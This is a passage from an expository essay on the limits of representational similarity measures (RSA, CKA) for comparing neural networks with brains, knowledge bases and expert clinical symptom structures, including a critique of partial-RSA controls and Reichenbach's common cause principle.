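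The rank correlation between BERT's distances and this matrix was 0.04, but a simple classifier trained on the same vectors identified the relation type 79% of the time, against a chance level of one third. Gawin concludes that BERT has relational signals but no organised relational schemas. In less psychological terms, relation type has very little effect on the distances, as in an extreme version of the four-item rectangle in the previous section. After Gawin trained BERT on the three labels, the correlation rose to 0.77, close to the maximum of about 0.82 that ties in the reference matrix allow. However, this training optimised for something close to what the correlation measures.

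A well-chosen subspace can reveal relations that are hard to see in the full geometry. *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs* (2026) reports a subspace in which the distance between two entities indicates whether they are related and the direction indicates how. The relations came from a description in the prompt, not from training. The result therefore concerns how a model represents new facts while reading, and it is little evidence of how closely the model's stored knowledge resembles Wikidata.

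Ambiguous words are less of a problem when a model processes them in context. In *On Entity Identification in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) collected mentions of named entities in about 160,000 sentences and measured whether mentions of the same entity cluster together in GPT-2, Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral. In the first layer of Llama-2 7B, mentions of the country Georgia and the American state are mixed together. By layer 8 they are clearly separated, and the separation score for ambiguous mentions has risen from 0.38 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1.

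Sakata and colleagues also found that random vectors score almost perfectly on their measure in high dimensions. They therefore reduced the embeddings to 20 dimensions, choosing the directions that best separate the labelled entities. FastText, a set of fixed word vectors, is a fairer comparison than the random vectors because it was reduced in the same way. The language models outscored both. The researchers describe the result as a form of isomorphism with real-world knowledge, but the only structure they tested was whether two mentions refer to the same thing. A model could score well by placing the mentions of each entity in a tight cluster, even if the clusters were scattered at random.

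*Taxonomy-aware distances between scholarly topic profiles via an exact simplex embedding* (2026) offers a more informative test for relations between concepts at different levels of a hierarchy. It compares text embeddings of research topics with a taxonomy that groups topics into subfields, fields and domains. For each topic, it takes two others, one a single level farther away in the taxonomy than the other, and checks whether the nearer one has the more similar embedding. The nearer topic did so more than 69% of the time at each of the three levels, compared with 50% if there were no relationship. None of 1,999 shuffles scored as high, even though they exchanged embeddings only among topics with descriptions of similar length. Shuffling only among concepts with similar word frequency would address the main doubt about Christiansen and colleagues' retrieval scores.

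The structure of a model's representations is easier to trace to its source when the model is trained on facts from a known graph. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) studies chains of two facts, in which one entity leads to a second and the second to a third. The middle entities had more similar representations when they shared more of the entities on either side, or more of the relations leading into them. Sharing more of the relations leading out of them made almost no difference.

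Common words are probably also the most favourable case. *Knowledge Homophily in Large Language Models* (2025) tested GPT-3.5 on facts from WD50K, a subset of Wikidata, and found that the model tends to have similar levels of knowledge about entities that are close together in the graph. The study tested answers rather than embeddings, but it suggests that a match measured on 20,000 everyday words may not hold in parts of the graph that a model knows poorly. The graph's structure alone may also be a poor guide to where those parts are. *Efficient Knowledge Probing of Large Language Models by Adapting Pre-trained Embeddings* (2025) tested several kinds of embedding as predictors of which facts a language model knows, and found ULTRA, a model that embeds graph structure, less suitable than models that embed text.

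## High scores between systems that use different features

Even a score well above chance does not show which properties of the items produced the match. Suppose one system represents only whether a thing is an animal or a plant, and another represents only whether it is green. Both put dog and wolf at one point and oak and rose bush at another, so the RSA score between the two systems is 1. If the items are instead frog, fox, oak and copper beech (a tree with purple leaves), the first system puts the frog with the fox, while the second puts it with the oak. The score falls to −0.5, although neither system has changed.

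Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2023), in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, call the first result a mimic effect and the second a modulation effect. They trace both to second-order confounds. An ordinary confound is a property that happens to predict an item's category, while a second-order confound also reproduces the distances between categories, and RSA compares only distances.

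The researchers first produced both effects with two systems whose formulas they knew. One bases similarity on the straight-line distance between points on a plane, and the other on the angle between them as seen from the origin. When the points formed clusters around (1, 8) and (8, 1), points in different clusters were far apart and lay in very different directions from the origin, so the two tables of similarities correlated strongly. With clusters around (1, 1) and (8, 8), the correlation was low because the centres were just as far apart, about 9.9 units, but lay in the same direction from the origin.

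### Networks that classify by a single pixel

The next experiment used VGG-16, an image classifier, and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. Dujmović and colleagues trained one network normally and measured the distances between the ten categories in its last convolutional layer. They then searched for ten pixel positions, one for each category, such that the distances between positions had a rank correlation above 0.9 with the distances between categories. They changed the pixel at the category's position in each photograph and trained a second network on the altered photographs. For two further networks, they used positions whose distances were uncorrelated or negatively correlated with the category distances.

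All three pixel-trained networks classified the altered photographs perfectly but dropped to near chance when the pixel was missing. The normal network did equally well with and without the pixel, so the two kinds of network used entirely different features. Yet on the altered photographs, the RSA score between the normal network and the pixel-trained network with matching pixel distances was close to the noise ceiling, about as high as between two normally trained networks. The other two pixel-trained networks had much lower scores with the normal network, and all three had low scores when the pixel was missing.

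The three pixel-trained networks did not all score alike, as they should have if they had learned the same representation as the normal networks and differed only in the final step that turns it into a category. The choice of test images is a better reason for caution. The researchers computed RSA on 50 photographs, the five in each category whose activations were closest to the category's average. This selection makes category differences stand out and leaves out much of the variation within categories, where the networks would be more likely to disagree.

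The same method worked with existing recordings from the inferior temporal (IT) cortex, a region involved in recognising objects, of two macaques that had viewed 3,200 images in eight categories. The researchers added a white patch of 5 × 5 pixels to each image, at positions that matched the category distances in the recordings. They then trained a network on these images, and it came to rely on the patch alone. Its RSA score with the monkeys equalled that of a network trained on ordinary photographs. The monkeys had never seen the patches, so the network and the monkeys could not have been responding to the same feature.

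In both experiments the researchers had copied the target's own distances into the images, and a natural confound is unlikely to fit so well. But for the comparison with human IT cortex, they placed the pixels using only the hierarchy of the six categories, without brain data. Pixels for animate things were closer to each other than to pixels for inanimate things, and pixels for faces were closer to each other than to pixels for bodies. On 92 images, networks trained with these pixels matched the human data as well as a normal network did, while networks trained with randomly placed pixels scored significantly lower.

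This result matters most for comparisons with knowledge bases, because the pixel layout was in effect a small taxonomy. If distances in colour, texture or any other property follow WordNet's hierarchy, a vision model that encodes that property could score highly against WordNet even if it encoded nothing else about the categories. Dujmović and colleagues say that mistakenly inferring a shared mechanism from a high RSA score is "not just possible but also probable". Their experiments support "possible" better than "probable", and they say the results do not show whether such confounds lie behind any published score.

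### Changing the score but not the function

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, approached the problem from the other side. They kept what a network does almost fixed and changed its CKA. Their theorem starts with a set of points and an exact copy, which have a CKA of 1. In the copy, some of the points then move together in one direction. As the distance they move grows without limit, the CKA between the original and the copy approaches

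ρ/(1 − ρ) × (squared length of the mean of the unmoved points) / (average squared length of all points) × √D

Here ρ is the share of points that stay in place, lengths are measured from the centre of the original set, and D is an estimate of how many dimensions the original points effectively occupy.

Moving points far away in the copy distorts CKA = ⟨K, L⟩ / (‖K‖ ‖L‖) through the copy's kernel L. The largest entries of L grow with the square of the distance moved, and soon they reflect only which points moved. Dividing by ‖L‖ makes the rest of L negligible, so the score approaches the original's CKA with a yes-or-no feature, "moved". In the earlier example with dog, wolf, oak and rose at 0, 1, 5 and 7, moving only the wolf ever farther away brings the CKA between the model and its copy toward 0.21. With thousands of items, one outlier can bring it close to 0.

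Moving a layer's representations does not change the network's output if the direction of the move is at right angles to the next layer's weights. Davari and colleagues tested this on the last hidden layer of a CIFAR-10 classifier, using 10,000 images. They moved the representations of one class in a direction that did not cross the boundaries between classes. CKA quickly fell towards 0, while the same linear classifier still sorted both versions with over 90% accuracy. Moving the representation of a single image also lowered CKA drastically, but it had to be moved much farther.

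They then retrained a network to keep its outputs close to the original ones while bringing the table of CKA scores between its layers as close as possible to a chosen target. Accuracy was 85.9% originally, 85.5% after they made all the layers score as similar, and 85.4% after they made them all score as different. They also produced tables that resembled a Christmas tree, a goblin and a carrot, with accuracy between 85.3% and 85.7%. In the network whose layers all scored as similar, part of one class had moved far away from everything else, although the training goals did not require this. If the same images are far from the rest in two layers, both kernels mainly reflect that division and CKA approaches 1.

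Davari and colleagues note that the harmful transformations may never arise in many applications, and they do not conclude that CKA is useless. But some of these transformations occur without anyone deliberately introducing them. Their paper cites Nguyen and colleagues, who found that high CKA between the later layers of very large networks came from a few dominant images.

Duplicating features, like moving points, can lower the score between systems that compute the same function. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that duplication alone can reduce their linear CKA to 0. For example, suppose two networks both encode animal/plant and tame/wild with equal strength. If one network then holds ten copies of animal/plant and one of tame/wild, and the other holds the reverse, their CKA is 20/101, or about 0.20, although a linear readout can compute the same things from either network. A low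 score therefore does not prove that two systems use different features.

### Turning noise into a match

In *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024) adjusted random numbers step by step, without using a trained network, to raise their similarity to recordings from monkeys, stopping when the score came close to 1. Along the way, they tested whether a linear classifier could read the variables of the monkeys' task from the artificial data. In one dataset, recorded from the frontal eye field, monkeys had to attend to either the colour or the motion of moving dots. When CKA with these recordings came close to 1, the classifier was still less accurate at identifying the rule (colour or motion) from the artificial data than from the recordings.

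No single threshold separated good scores from bad ones. Cloos and colleagues noted the score at which the artificial data yielded 90% of the task information in the neural recordings. In one dataset from the prefrontal cortex, this score ranged from below 0.5 to almost 1, depending on the measure. On the measure based on the Procrustes angle, a score of 0.5 was enough to reach 90% in that dataset, but the frontal eye field data required 0.8.

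The optimisation exploited the fact that CKA weights each principal component by the square of its variance. Cloos and colleagues worked out what happens when noise of equal variance replaces one component k:

CKA ≈ (sum of λᵢ² over all i except k) / (sum of all λᵢ²)

where λᵢ is proportional to the variance along component i. For the cosine of the Procrustes angle, the formula is the same without the squares. Suppose the data have two components with variances of 10 and 1, and noise replaces the smaller. CKA is still 100/101, or 0.99, while the Procrustes cosine is 10/11, or 0.91. Cloos and colleagues rescale the Procrustes angle itself so that 1 means a perfect match, and that score falls to 0.73. An optimiser can therefore get nearly all of the available CKA by copying the first component, and has little to gain from the second until the score is already very high.

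Random data with the same variances as the recordings reproduced the order in which the optimisation picked up the components. This suggests that what a given score required depended largely on the variances rather than on anything specific to brains. The experiment shows what can be true of two systems with a high score, but not how often trained models reach high scores in this way, since researchers do not normally train models to maximise CKA with monkey recordings.

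### Large variance and small variance

The components to which CKA gives little weight often contain task information. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) removed principal components from BERT's representations, smallest first, and compared the result with the original. They counted a change as detectable once it exceeded the usual difference between two BERT models trained from different random starting points. In the last layer, the CKA difference reached this threshold only after they had removed 97% of the components. By then, the accuracy of a probe that classified film reviews as positive or negative had fallen from 80% to 63%, where chance is 50%.

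Procrustes distance registered the change after 85% of the components were gone, when accuracy was down to 70%. A version of canonical correlation analysis registered it earlier still, at 55% and an accuracy of 75%, but it was too sensitive to the random start. It put the seventh layers of two BERT models with different random starts farther apart than the seventh layer and any other layer of the same model. Ding and colleagues favour Procrustes distance as the best compromise, though they found a set of models on which no measure predicted performance on unfamiliar data better than chance. According to the survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), few studies have examined how such measures relate to what networks do, and those studies rank the measures differently.

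Variance is a poor weight for features because one feature can take up more of it than another that the network relies on equally. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks to report two features of a string of 32 binary digits. The easy feature was the value of one digit, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other digits was odd. The networks learned to report both perfectly, and each feature determined exactly one output, yet the easy feature took up far more of the variance in the last hidden layer. A plot of the first two principal components showed two clusters, split entirely by the easy feature.

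The researchers also checked that the networks used both features. They computed the average difference in activity between inputs with and without a feature, then added it to the network's activity or subtracted it. This flipped the network's answer for that feature without changing its answer for the other, unless the change in activity was extremely large. A smaller change was enough to flip the answer for the hard feature, as one would expect if that feature occupied less of the space.

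Part of the imbalance comes from the order of learning, because the gap narrowed when the networks learned the hard feature first. Another part arises because a hard feature can be computed in many ways. *Representation biases* (2025) explains that these different ways spread the feature's variance over more dimensions, and that networks trained on the same task then resemble each other less. Features present in 10% of the training examples also accounted for less variance than equally difficult ones present in half of them. The direction of the bias can vary with architecture. Among image classifiers trained to report colour, texture and shape, plain convolutional networks favoured colour, while ResNets, which have shortcut connections between layers, favoured shape.

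Lampinen and colleagues' result makes it risky to treat a similarity score as a measure of how much a model uses a feature. The earlier rectangle, whose long side separated animals from plants, had a CKA of 0.97 with the animal/plant division, but a model with this geometry could use the tame/wild distinction just as much.

Broad category is often the feature with the most variance. *Dogs aren’t Cars* (2026), a workshop paper from the machine-learning conference ICLR, argues that CKA conflates agreement about categories with agreement about individual images, and that agreement about categories dominates the score whenever the images span many categories. For example, suppose two models each separate two categories along one direction, which accounts for half of the model's variance, and spread the other half evenly over 50 directions unrelated to the other model's. With enough items, their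 CKA is about 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.25/50), or 0.98, across both categories, but close to 0 within either one.

Among the vision models in the workshop paper, those with the lowest capacity agreed most under CKA. Recent work had proposed a different group, a family of architectures, as the best candidate for a universal representation. The paper's explanation is that small models lack the capacity for distinctive representations and learn only what any competent classifier must learn. That is plausible, but low-capacity models may differ from the rest in other ways too. The paper's second test, which used only images of dog breeds, is more direct. It removed the signal from broad categories and revealed the disagreements between architectures.

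### What better stimuli can repair

Defenders of RSA can reply that many of these experiments misuse it. They can argue that RSA is a tool for comparing rival models on stimuli for which the models predict different geometries, and that a single high score was never supposed to identify a mechanism. Dujmović and colleagues largely agree, saying that their results don't discredit RSA itself and recommending it for testing matrices built from explicit hypotheses. They also recommend "controversial stimuli", images on which models make conflicting predictions. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (one of RSA's inventors) designed these in 2020.

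Such stimuli, like the frog and the copper beech for colour, remove a mimic effect if the researcher knows the confound. *Inferring DNN-brain alignment using representational similarity analyses can be problematic*, a shorter paper on the same simulations, therefore recommends experiments that alter images to break the confounds. Unknown confounds are harder to remove because photographs contain too many features to list, and Dujmović and colleagues know of no statistical method that fully eliminates a confound the experimenter has not identified.

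Comparisons with knowledge bases are also harder to control. An experimenter can erase a pixel from a photograph but cannot change which properties dogs have, or which words appear near "dog" in a model's training text. Researchers can only choose other items, and sometimes no items separate the two explanations. When such items exist, researchers can test several reference matrices on the items on which the matrices disagree.

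Better stimuli also work well when broad categories dominate, as the dog breeds show. The same approach would expose the hard feature in Lampinen and colleagues' networks, because the easy feature contributes no variance when it has the same value in every input. This requires knowing which feature dominates and being able to hold it constant. Even then, a feature's share of the remaining variance doesn't measure how much the network depends on it.

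Other failures depend little on the stimuli. Duplicated features lower CKA on any items that vary in those features, and a network trained to produce a carrot-shaped table of scores still did so on held-out test images. Changing the measure helps more against outliers than changing the items. Displacing one item among 100 affects only 2% of the distances, so RSA with a rank correlation changes little, and most other items keep the same neighbours.

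Dujmović and colleagues and Davari and colleagues advise researchers to report several measures, which is only useful if the measures can disagree. For the frontal eye field recordings, Cloos and colleagues found that a high Procrustes score guaranteed a high CKA score but not the reverse, so adding CKA to a high Procrustes score would have provided no independent support. Ramirez (2026), in *Why “Convergent Evidence” and “Representational Similarity Analysis” Fail as Methodological Principles*, objects more broadly to treating agreement between methods as a principle of inference. According to *Deep convolutional neural networks are not mechanistic explanations of object recognition* (2024), disagreement is also hard to interpret, because different similarity measures match different mechanisms in the network and the brain, and nothing in RSA determines which mechanism matters for recognising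 objects.

A more radical defence is that the geometry is the representation. On this view, which philosophers call holism, a representation gets its meaning from its relations to the system's other representations, not from a link to something in the world. If holism is right, the pixel-trained network and the normal one did share a representation, whatever features they used. But holism leaves open which items to include when comparing the relations. The systems that represent animals and greenness have identical geometries for one set of four items and conflicting ones for another, so even a holist would need to test them on a wide range of items before concluding that they represent the world alike.

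## Clinical symptoms: testing an expert structure against rival structures

When several structures could have produced the same score, a researcher can build a reference matrix for each and compare how well each fits the embedding space. This offers some protection against the mimic effect, in which two systems match although they use different features. Zhu, Duan and Li (2026) applied this approach to online mental health communities in *Do LLM Embedding Spaces Recover Expert Structure?*. They asked whether text-embedding models place two communities close together because the conditions share symptoms, or because the posts are similar in subject, emotional tone or style.

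### One reference matrix for each hypothesis

Lepori and McCoy (2020) had earlier used the method in a simpler setting in *Picking BERT's Brain*. They generated sentences such as "The doctors by the cars are ugly" to test whether BERT's last-layer vector for the verb reflects its subject (doctors) more than the nearer noun (cars). For each hypothesis, they built artificial vectors by joining the verb's GloVe vector to that of the noun in question. For a baseline, they joined the verb's vector to that of a random noun from outside the sentence. They then computed RSA scores between BERT's vectors and each of the three sets on 200 sentences, and repeated this for 100 samples.

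The average score was 0.524 for the subject, 0.478 for the nearer noun and 0.440 for the random noun. The random-noun baseline is high because half of every artificial vector is the verb itself, and BERT's vectors also reflect whether the verb is "is" or "are". Lepori and McCoy therefore interpret only the differences between scores. The subject scored higher consistently enough to give a p-value below 0.001. But all 100 samples came from the same 1,863 sentences with a small vocabulary, so the p-value is weak evidence about English in general.

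A further experiment tested whether word order could explain the result. In "The person believes that the politician loves himself", the pronoun refers to the second noun, but if "him" replaces "himself", it refers to the first. BERT's pronoun vectors fitted the correct noun better in both cases (0.717 to 0.696 for "himself" and 0.726 to 0.715 for "him"), so a preference for one position cannot explain the result.

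In 2019, Chrupała and Alishahi compared several language models with a single reference built from syntax trees. Lepori and McCoy instead compared one model with several references. Papadimitriou and Prince call this kind of comparison hypothesis-driven RSA. *Structure Before Collapse* (2026) applies it to toy languages, using one matrix for the classes of meaning behind the data and another in which any two inputs with different output labels are as far apart as possible.

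In *Context Is King*, David and Fomin (2026) told language models that the only valid order of the weekdays was a scrambled one, then scored the models' geometry against both the scrambled and natural orders. Over ten scrambles, Gemma-31B averaged +0.87 with the scrambled order and −0.03 with the natural one. Random scrambles are unrelated to the natural order on average, so the two orders explain largely separate variation in the geometry. The natural order fitted better in the smaller Qwen-9B.

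### Fourteen symptoms and 28 communities

Zhu and colleagues used posts written between 2018 and 2020 in 28 Reddit communities. Seventeen concern mental health, such as r/depression and r/ptsd, and the other 11 include r/jokes and r/personalfinance. The researchers recorded whether each of 14 symptoms, including depressed mood, sleep disturbance and suicidality, applied to each community. A symptom counted if the community's own description or rules mentioned it, if the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual listed it for the condition, or if it was a defining symptom in the RDoC research framework. Two annotators, one with a background in clinical psychology and the other in computational linguistics, independently coded all 392 community-symptom pairs. They disagreed on 23, which a third person settled.

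The distance between two communities is the Jaccard distance between their profiles. r/depression has nine symptoms and r/bipolarreddit has eight of the same nine, so they are 1/9, or 0.11, apart. r/depression and r/anxiety share four of the ten symptoms that appear in either profile, so they are 0.6 apart.

Some of the other distances are odd. The r/autism profile contains only social withdrawal, and the r/adhd profile lacks it, so the two are at the maximum distance of 1, as far apart as r/autism and r/jokes. Sleep disturbance appears in 16 of the 17 mental-health profiles, so it hardly distinguishes between them. Zhu and colleagues present the matrix as a benchmark, not as a clinical classification.

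The models were two sizes of Qwen3-Embedding, with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters. The researchers averaged the embeddings of each community's posts into a single vector, called a prototype, and measured cosine distances between prototypes. They did this before and after fine-tuning the models to predict which community a post came from. The fine-tuned models reached accuracies of about 83% and 87%, but a model could sort posts perfectly with all 28 communities equally far apart, so accuracy can't show whether the distances reflect symptoms.

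The table gives the rank correlation between each model's distances and the expert matrix, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Communities | 0.6B, pretrained | 0.6B, fine-tuned | 4B, pretrained | 4B, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 on mental health | 0.541 (0.404–0.658) | 0.712 (0.617–0.791) | 0.628 (0.506–0.731) | 0.763 (0.675–0.834) |
| All 28 | 0.703 (0.658–0.741) | 0.758 (0.728–0.781) | 0.735 (0.695–0.766) | 0.789 (0.762–0.812) |
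| All 28, controlling for domain | 0.567 (0.481–0.638) | 0.651 (0.581–0.706) | 0.609 (0.526–0.679) | 0.682 (0.615–0.741) |

Zhu and colleagues treat the first row as the main result. Fine-tuning raised the score by 0.17 for the smaller model and 0.14 for the larger one. The training labels were community names, not symptoms, so the gain is not circular in the way Gawin's was when he trained BERT on the relation types that defined his reference matrix. The evidence that larger models do better is weaker, since it comes from only two models and their intervals overlap considerably.

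The intervals come from resampling posts, so they show only how stable the scores are for these particular communities. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* recommends also resampling the items, here the communities, to support claims about new ones. With only 17 communities, this would probably widen the intervals.

### Controlling for a rival structure

The scores for all 28 communities are higher, but they are weaker evidence. Zhu and colleagues built a domain matrix that records only whether two communities are on the same side of the divide between mental health and everything else. Its correlation with the expert matrix is 0.71. A model that represented only this divide would therefore score 0.71, slightly above the smaller pretrained model's 0.703.

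Partial RSA asks how much of the agreement remains once a rival is held constant. Write M for the model's distances, E for the expert matrix and R for the rival:

r(M, E | R) = (r_ME − r_MR × r_ER) / √((1 − r_MR²)(1 − r_ER²))

The product in the numerator is the correlation that M and E would have if they were related only through R. The denominator rescales the remainder by the variation in M and E that R does not explain. Using Spearman coefficients for all three correlations gives a rank version.

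Suppose a model correlates 0.40 with the expert matrix and 0.60 with a rival, and the two references correlate 0.55. The model's partial correlation with the expert matrix, controlling for the rival, is (0.40 − 0.60 × 0.55) / √(0.64 × 0.6975), or about 0.10. Most of the apparent agreement with the experts came from variation that their matrix shares with the rival. The model's partial correlation with the rival, controlling for the expert matrix, is about 0.50.

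In the Reddit study, controlling for domain leaves correlations of between 0.567 and 0.682. A third structure, involving neither symptoms nor a simple two-way divide, could produce these values, so they are weaker evidence of symptom structure than they appear. The problem starts with the 11 control communities, to which Zhu and colleagues assigned no symptoms. For two empty profiles, the Jaccard formula divides zero by zero, so the researchers had to choose a distance. In a calculation from the published profiles, the expert and domain matrices correlate at about 0.91 if that distance is 0 and at about 0.70 if it is 1. The reported value is 0.71, so the researchers presumably used 1, which puts r/jokes as far from r/guns as from r/depression.

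Suppose a model placed all 17 mental-health communities at one point and scattered the other 11 far from it and from one another. Its geometry would contain no information about which conditions share symptoms, yet its score with such an expert matrix would be about 0.95, or about 0.89 after controlling for domain. Both scores are higher than those of any model in the study. Scores computed across all 28 communities are therefore poor evidence of symptom structure, and the case for it depends on the results within the 17 mental-health communities.

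### Affect, style and topic

Zhu and colleagues controlled for four other rival structures, one at a time. The first was affect, computed from a lexicon that rates words for pleasantness, arousal and dominance. The others were writing style (such as sentence length and the frequency of function words), the categories of LIWC (a program that counts emotional, social and cognitive words), and the mix of topics in a community's posts. The ranges below cover the two models before and after fine-tuning.

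| Rival structure | Correlation with the model | Expert score after control |
|---|---|---|
| Affect | 0.10–0.20 | 0.68–0.76 |
| Writing style | 0.26–0.31 | 0.64–0.71 |
| LIWC categories | 0.41–0.46 | 0.57–0.62 |
| Topics | 0.58–0.62 | 0.42–0.49 |

Adjusting for topics lowers the expert score most, but the adjusted values are hard to reconcile with the unadjusted ones. The larger fine-tuned model correlates 0.789 with the expert matrix and 0.58 with the topic matrix. With those values, the standard formula gives an adjusted score of at least about 0.66, however the expert and topic matrices correlate with each other, but Zhu and colleagues report 0.49. They may have used other unadjusted scores or a different adjustment. If the standard formula applies, more of the agreement with the expert matrix remains after adjustment than they report.

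The topic matrix is also an awkward rival. The researchers fitted the topic model separately in each embedding space, so the matrix is partly a product of the model under test. People who write about depression also write about sleep and loss of interest, so controlling for topic may remove some of the symptom structure as well. Whether to control for topic depends on the causal relationship between topics and symptoms.

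A greater problem is that these controls appear to use all 28 communities. The smaller pretrained model scores 0.68 after the adjustment for affect, far above its 0.541 on the mental-health communities alone. The structure that could inflate the full-set score is therefore still present, and the controls do not show whether style or topic explains the main result.

Affect can be ruled out more firmly. Controlling for a rival removes a correlation completely only if the product of the rival's correlations with the model and with the expert matrix is at least as large as the original correlation. Among the 17 communities, the affect matrix correlates only 0.21 with the expert matrix, so the product cannot exceed 0.21, well below the original 0.541. This applies only to affect as measured by the lexicon, which rates single words without regard to context.

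Controlling for a rival structure removes only part of its influence if the rival is measured poorly. Suppose the model and the experts correlate at 0.40, and a rival fully explains this because it correlates 0.60 with the model and 0.67 with the experts. If noise in the rival matrix lowers both of those correlations by a fifth, the partial correlation between the model and the experts is 0.19 instead of 0, and a researcher could mistake the remainder for expert structure.

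### Posts near the boundaries

A correlation over all pairs can hide failures between particular communities, so Zhu and colleagues also examined individual posts. A post counts as confused if it lies closer to another community's prototype than to its own. It is ambiguous between two communities if it lies about equally far from both prototypes. Their boundary alignment score is the average share of ambiguous posts for pairs of communities with similar symptom profiles, minus the average share for all other pairs. A high score means that the model separates communities less clearly when the experts also consider them close.

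The researchers use a simple model to explain what fine-tuning might do. Each community is a round, normally distributed cloud with standard deviation σ. If two centres are a distance Δ apart, the share of posts on the wrong side of the midpoint is Φ(−Δ/2σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This share is 16% when the centres are 2σ apart and 2.3% when they are 4σ apart. If fine-tuning pushes dissimilar communities apart and leaves similar ones where they were, most of the remaining confusion will be between similar ones. In a simulation with six artificial categories, the boundary alignment score rose from 0.237 to 0.521.

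The simulation assumed the pattern of separation that produces this result, so it illustrates the idea but does not test it on Reddit. The evidence from real posts is qualitative. Topics at blurred boundaries are emotional or situational stories that several communities share, while topics at sharp boundaries have a specialised vocabulary. Zhu and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning concentrates the remaining confusion among communities with similar symptoms. But two communities can tell the same stories without having the same symptoms, and the model's geometry would then differ from the expert matrix.

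### When the rival explains the score

In another clinical study, the rival structure accounted for nearly all of the agreement. Lin (2026), in *COMPASS 2.0*, used recorded interviews with 189 people who had also completed a depression questionnaire and a post-traumatic stress questionnaire. Lin used an embedding model to measure how similar each person's speech was to each of the 25 questionnaire items. Two items counted as close if a person's speech tended to resemble one when it resembled the other. Lin compared this geometry with the correlations among people's answers and with the similarity of the items' wording.

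The speech geometry correlated 0.42 with the answers and 0.68 with the wording, which correlated 0.59 with each other. Controlling for wording, the partial correlation with the answers is therefore (0.42 − 0.68 × 0.59) / √(0.538 × 0.652), or 0.03. In a second sample of 86 people, the same control reduced the correlation with the answers from 0.36 to 0.13. The correlation falls because both questionnaires ask about sleep in almost the same words, so any talk of sleep raises the scores of both items, whether or not the two sleep problems occur together.

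Lin also found no agreement beyond wording in the main test, which was preregistered and corrected for wording more strictly. In simulations, however, that test detected a moderately strong symptom structure only 15% of the time, so such a structure may still exist. Speech did contain information about individuals, since depression scores derived from it with a different scoring model correlated 0.54 with people's own totals. The item geometry could not have shown this, because its agreement with the answers stayed the same when Lin reassigned the answers to the wrong people.

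Zhu and colleagues' study is less exposed to this problem, since they coded symptoms as yes or no and did not embed their descriptions.

### Concreteness and human judgements

A rival structure can also explain part of a match but not most of it. In *The Representational Alignment between Humans and Language Models*, Iaia, Choksi and colleagues (2025) asked 40 people to pick the odd one out in sets of three German nouns. The 9,880 sets covered every combination of three from 40 nouns, and the choices gave a distance for each pair of nouns. The rank correlations between these distances and the embeddings of five older models were 0.53 for word2vec, 0.51 for fastText, 0.37 for BERT-large, 0.24 for BERT-base and 0.14 for GPT-2.

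They suspected that much of this agreement came from concreteness, which distinguishes words like "table" from words like "justice". To test this, they trained a ridge regression to predict each word's embedding from its concreteness, subtracted the prediction and ran the RSA again. They did the same for word frequency, word length and spelling similarity. This method removes a property from the embeddings, whereas partial RSA adjusts the correlation between matrices.

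Removing concreteness lowered the correlations by 20% on average, and no other property had a comparable effect. A 20% drop would lower word2vec's correlation from 0.53 to about 0.42. About four fifths of the correlation therefore remained on average, although Iaia and colleagues describe the agreement as "substantially driven by concreteness". Frequency, length and spelling are unlikely to account for the rest, because none of them was related to the human judgements once the other properties were held constant. Some of it could still be due to concreteness, because the regression removes only linear effects.

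The choice of nouns probably increased the effect. The researchers took all 40 from one cluster of related words and selected them to vary in concreteness, so differences in subject matter could contribute less to the agreement between people and models. Concreteness would have explained little in a list of animals and furniture, because all of those nouns are concrete.

### Rivals without a matrix

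A comparison of this kind can show that one structure fits better than the rivals the researchers tested. In the Reddit study, the expert matrix correlates more strongly with every model than affect, style, LIWC categories or topics do, at least across all 28 communities. But communities could also write alike for other reasons. For example, the same people may post in both r/depression and r/suicidewatch and bring their writing habits with them. A matrix of shared users would test this, and it might well correlate with the symptom profiles, since people with several symptoms have reason to join several communities. For the 17 mental-health communities, the scores of 0.54 to 0.76 favour shared symptoms over emotional tone as the lexicon measures it, but they do not rule out shared users as an explanation.

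## How a common cause produces a match

A partial correlation shows whether two matrices still agree after adjusting for a third, but not what made them agree. To explain the agreement, a researcher has to reason from correlations to causes.

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed a rule for doing this in *The Direction of Time*, which came out in 1956, after his death. Suppose two events A and B happen together more often than they would if they were unrelated, so that p(A and B) is greater than p(A) × p(B). According to Reichenbach's common cause principle, either A causes B, or B causes A, or an earlier event C causes both. If C is the whole explanation, A and B must be unrelated once we know whether C happened:

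p(A and B | C) = p(A | C) × p(B | C)

The same must hold when C did not happen. Reichenbach called this screening off.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) puts numbers on Reichenbach's example of a travelling theatre troupe whose two leading actors usually eat together. The food is tainted on 10% of nights. Each actor falls ill with probability 0.8 if it is tainted and 0.1 if it is not, so each is ill on 17% of nights. If the illnesses were independent, both actors would be ill on 2.9% of nights, but they are both ill on 7.3%. When the food is tainted, both are ill 64% of the time, which equals 0.8 × 0.8, so the food screens off one illness from the other.

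The food explains the correlation but not every joint illness. On 12% of the nights when both actors are ill, the food was fine. Similarly, word frequency could explain most of a match across thousands of word pairs without being the reason "dog" is near "wolf" in both spaces.

Two effects of a common cause need not resemble each other. Latin words beginning with "du" often correspond to Armenian words beginning with "erk", as in "duo" and "erku", both meaning "two". The sounds are quite different, but the regular correspondence is evidence that the languages share an ancestor, and RSA relies on the same kind of evidence.

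### Objections to the principle

In *Venetian sea levels, British bread prices* (2001), the philosopher Elliott Sober pointed out that any two quantities that rise steadily will be correlated, even if they are causally independent. Sea levels in Venice and bread prices in Britain have both risen for centuries, although neither affects the other and they have no obvious common cause.

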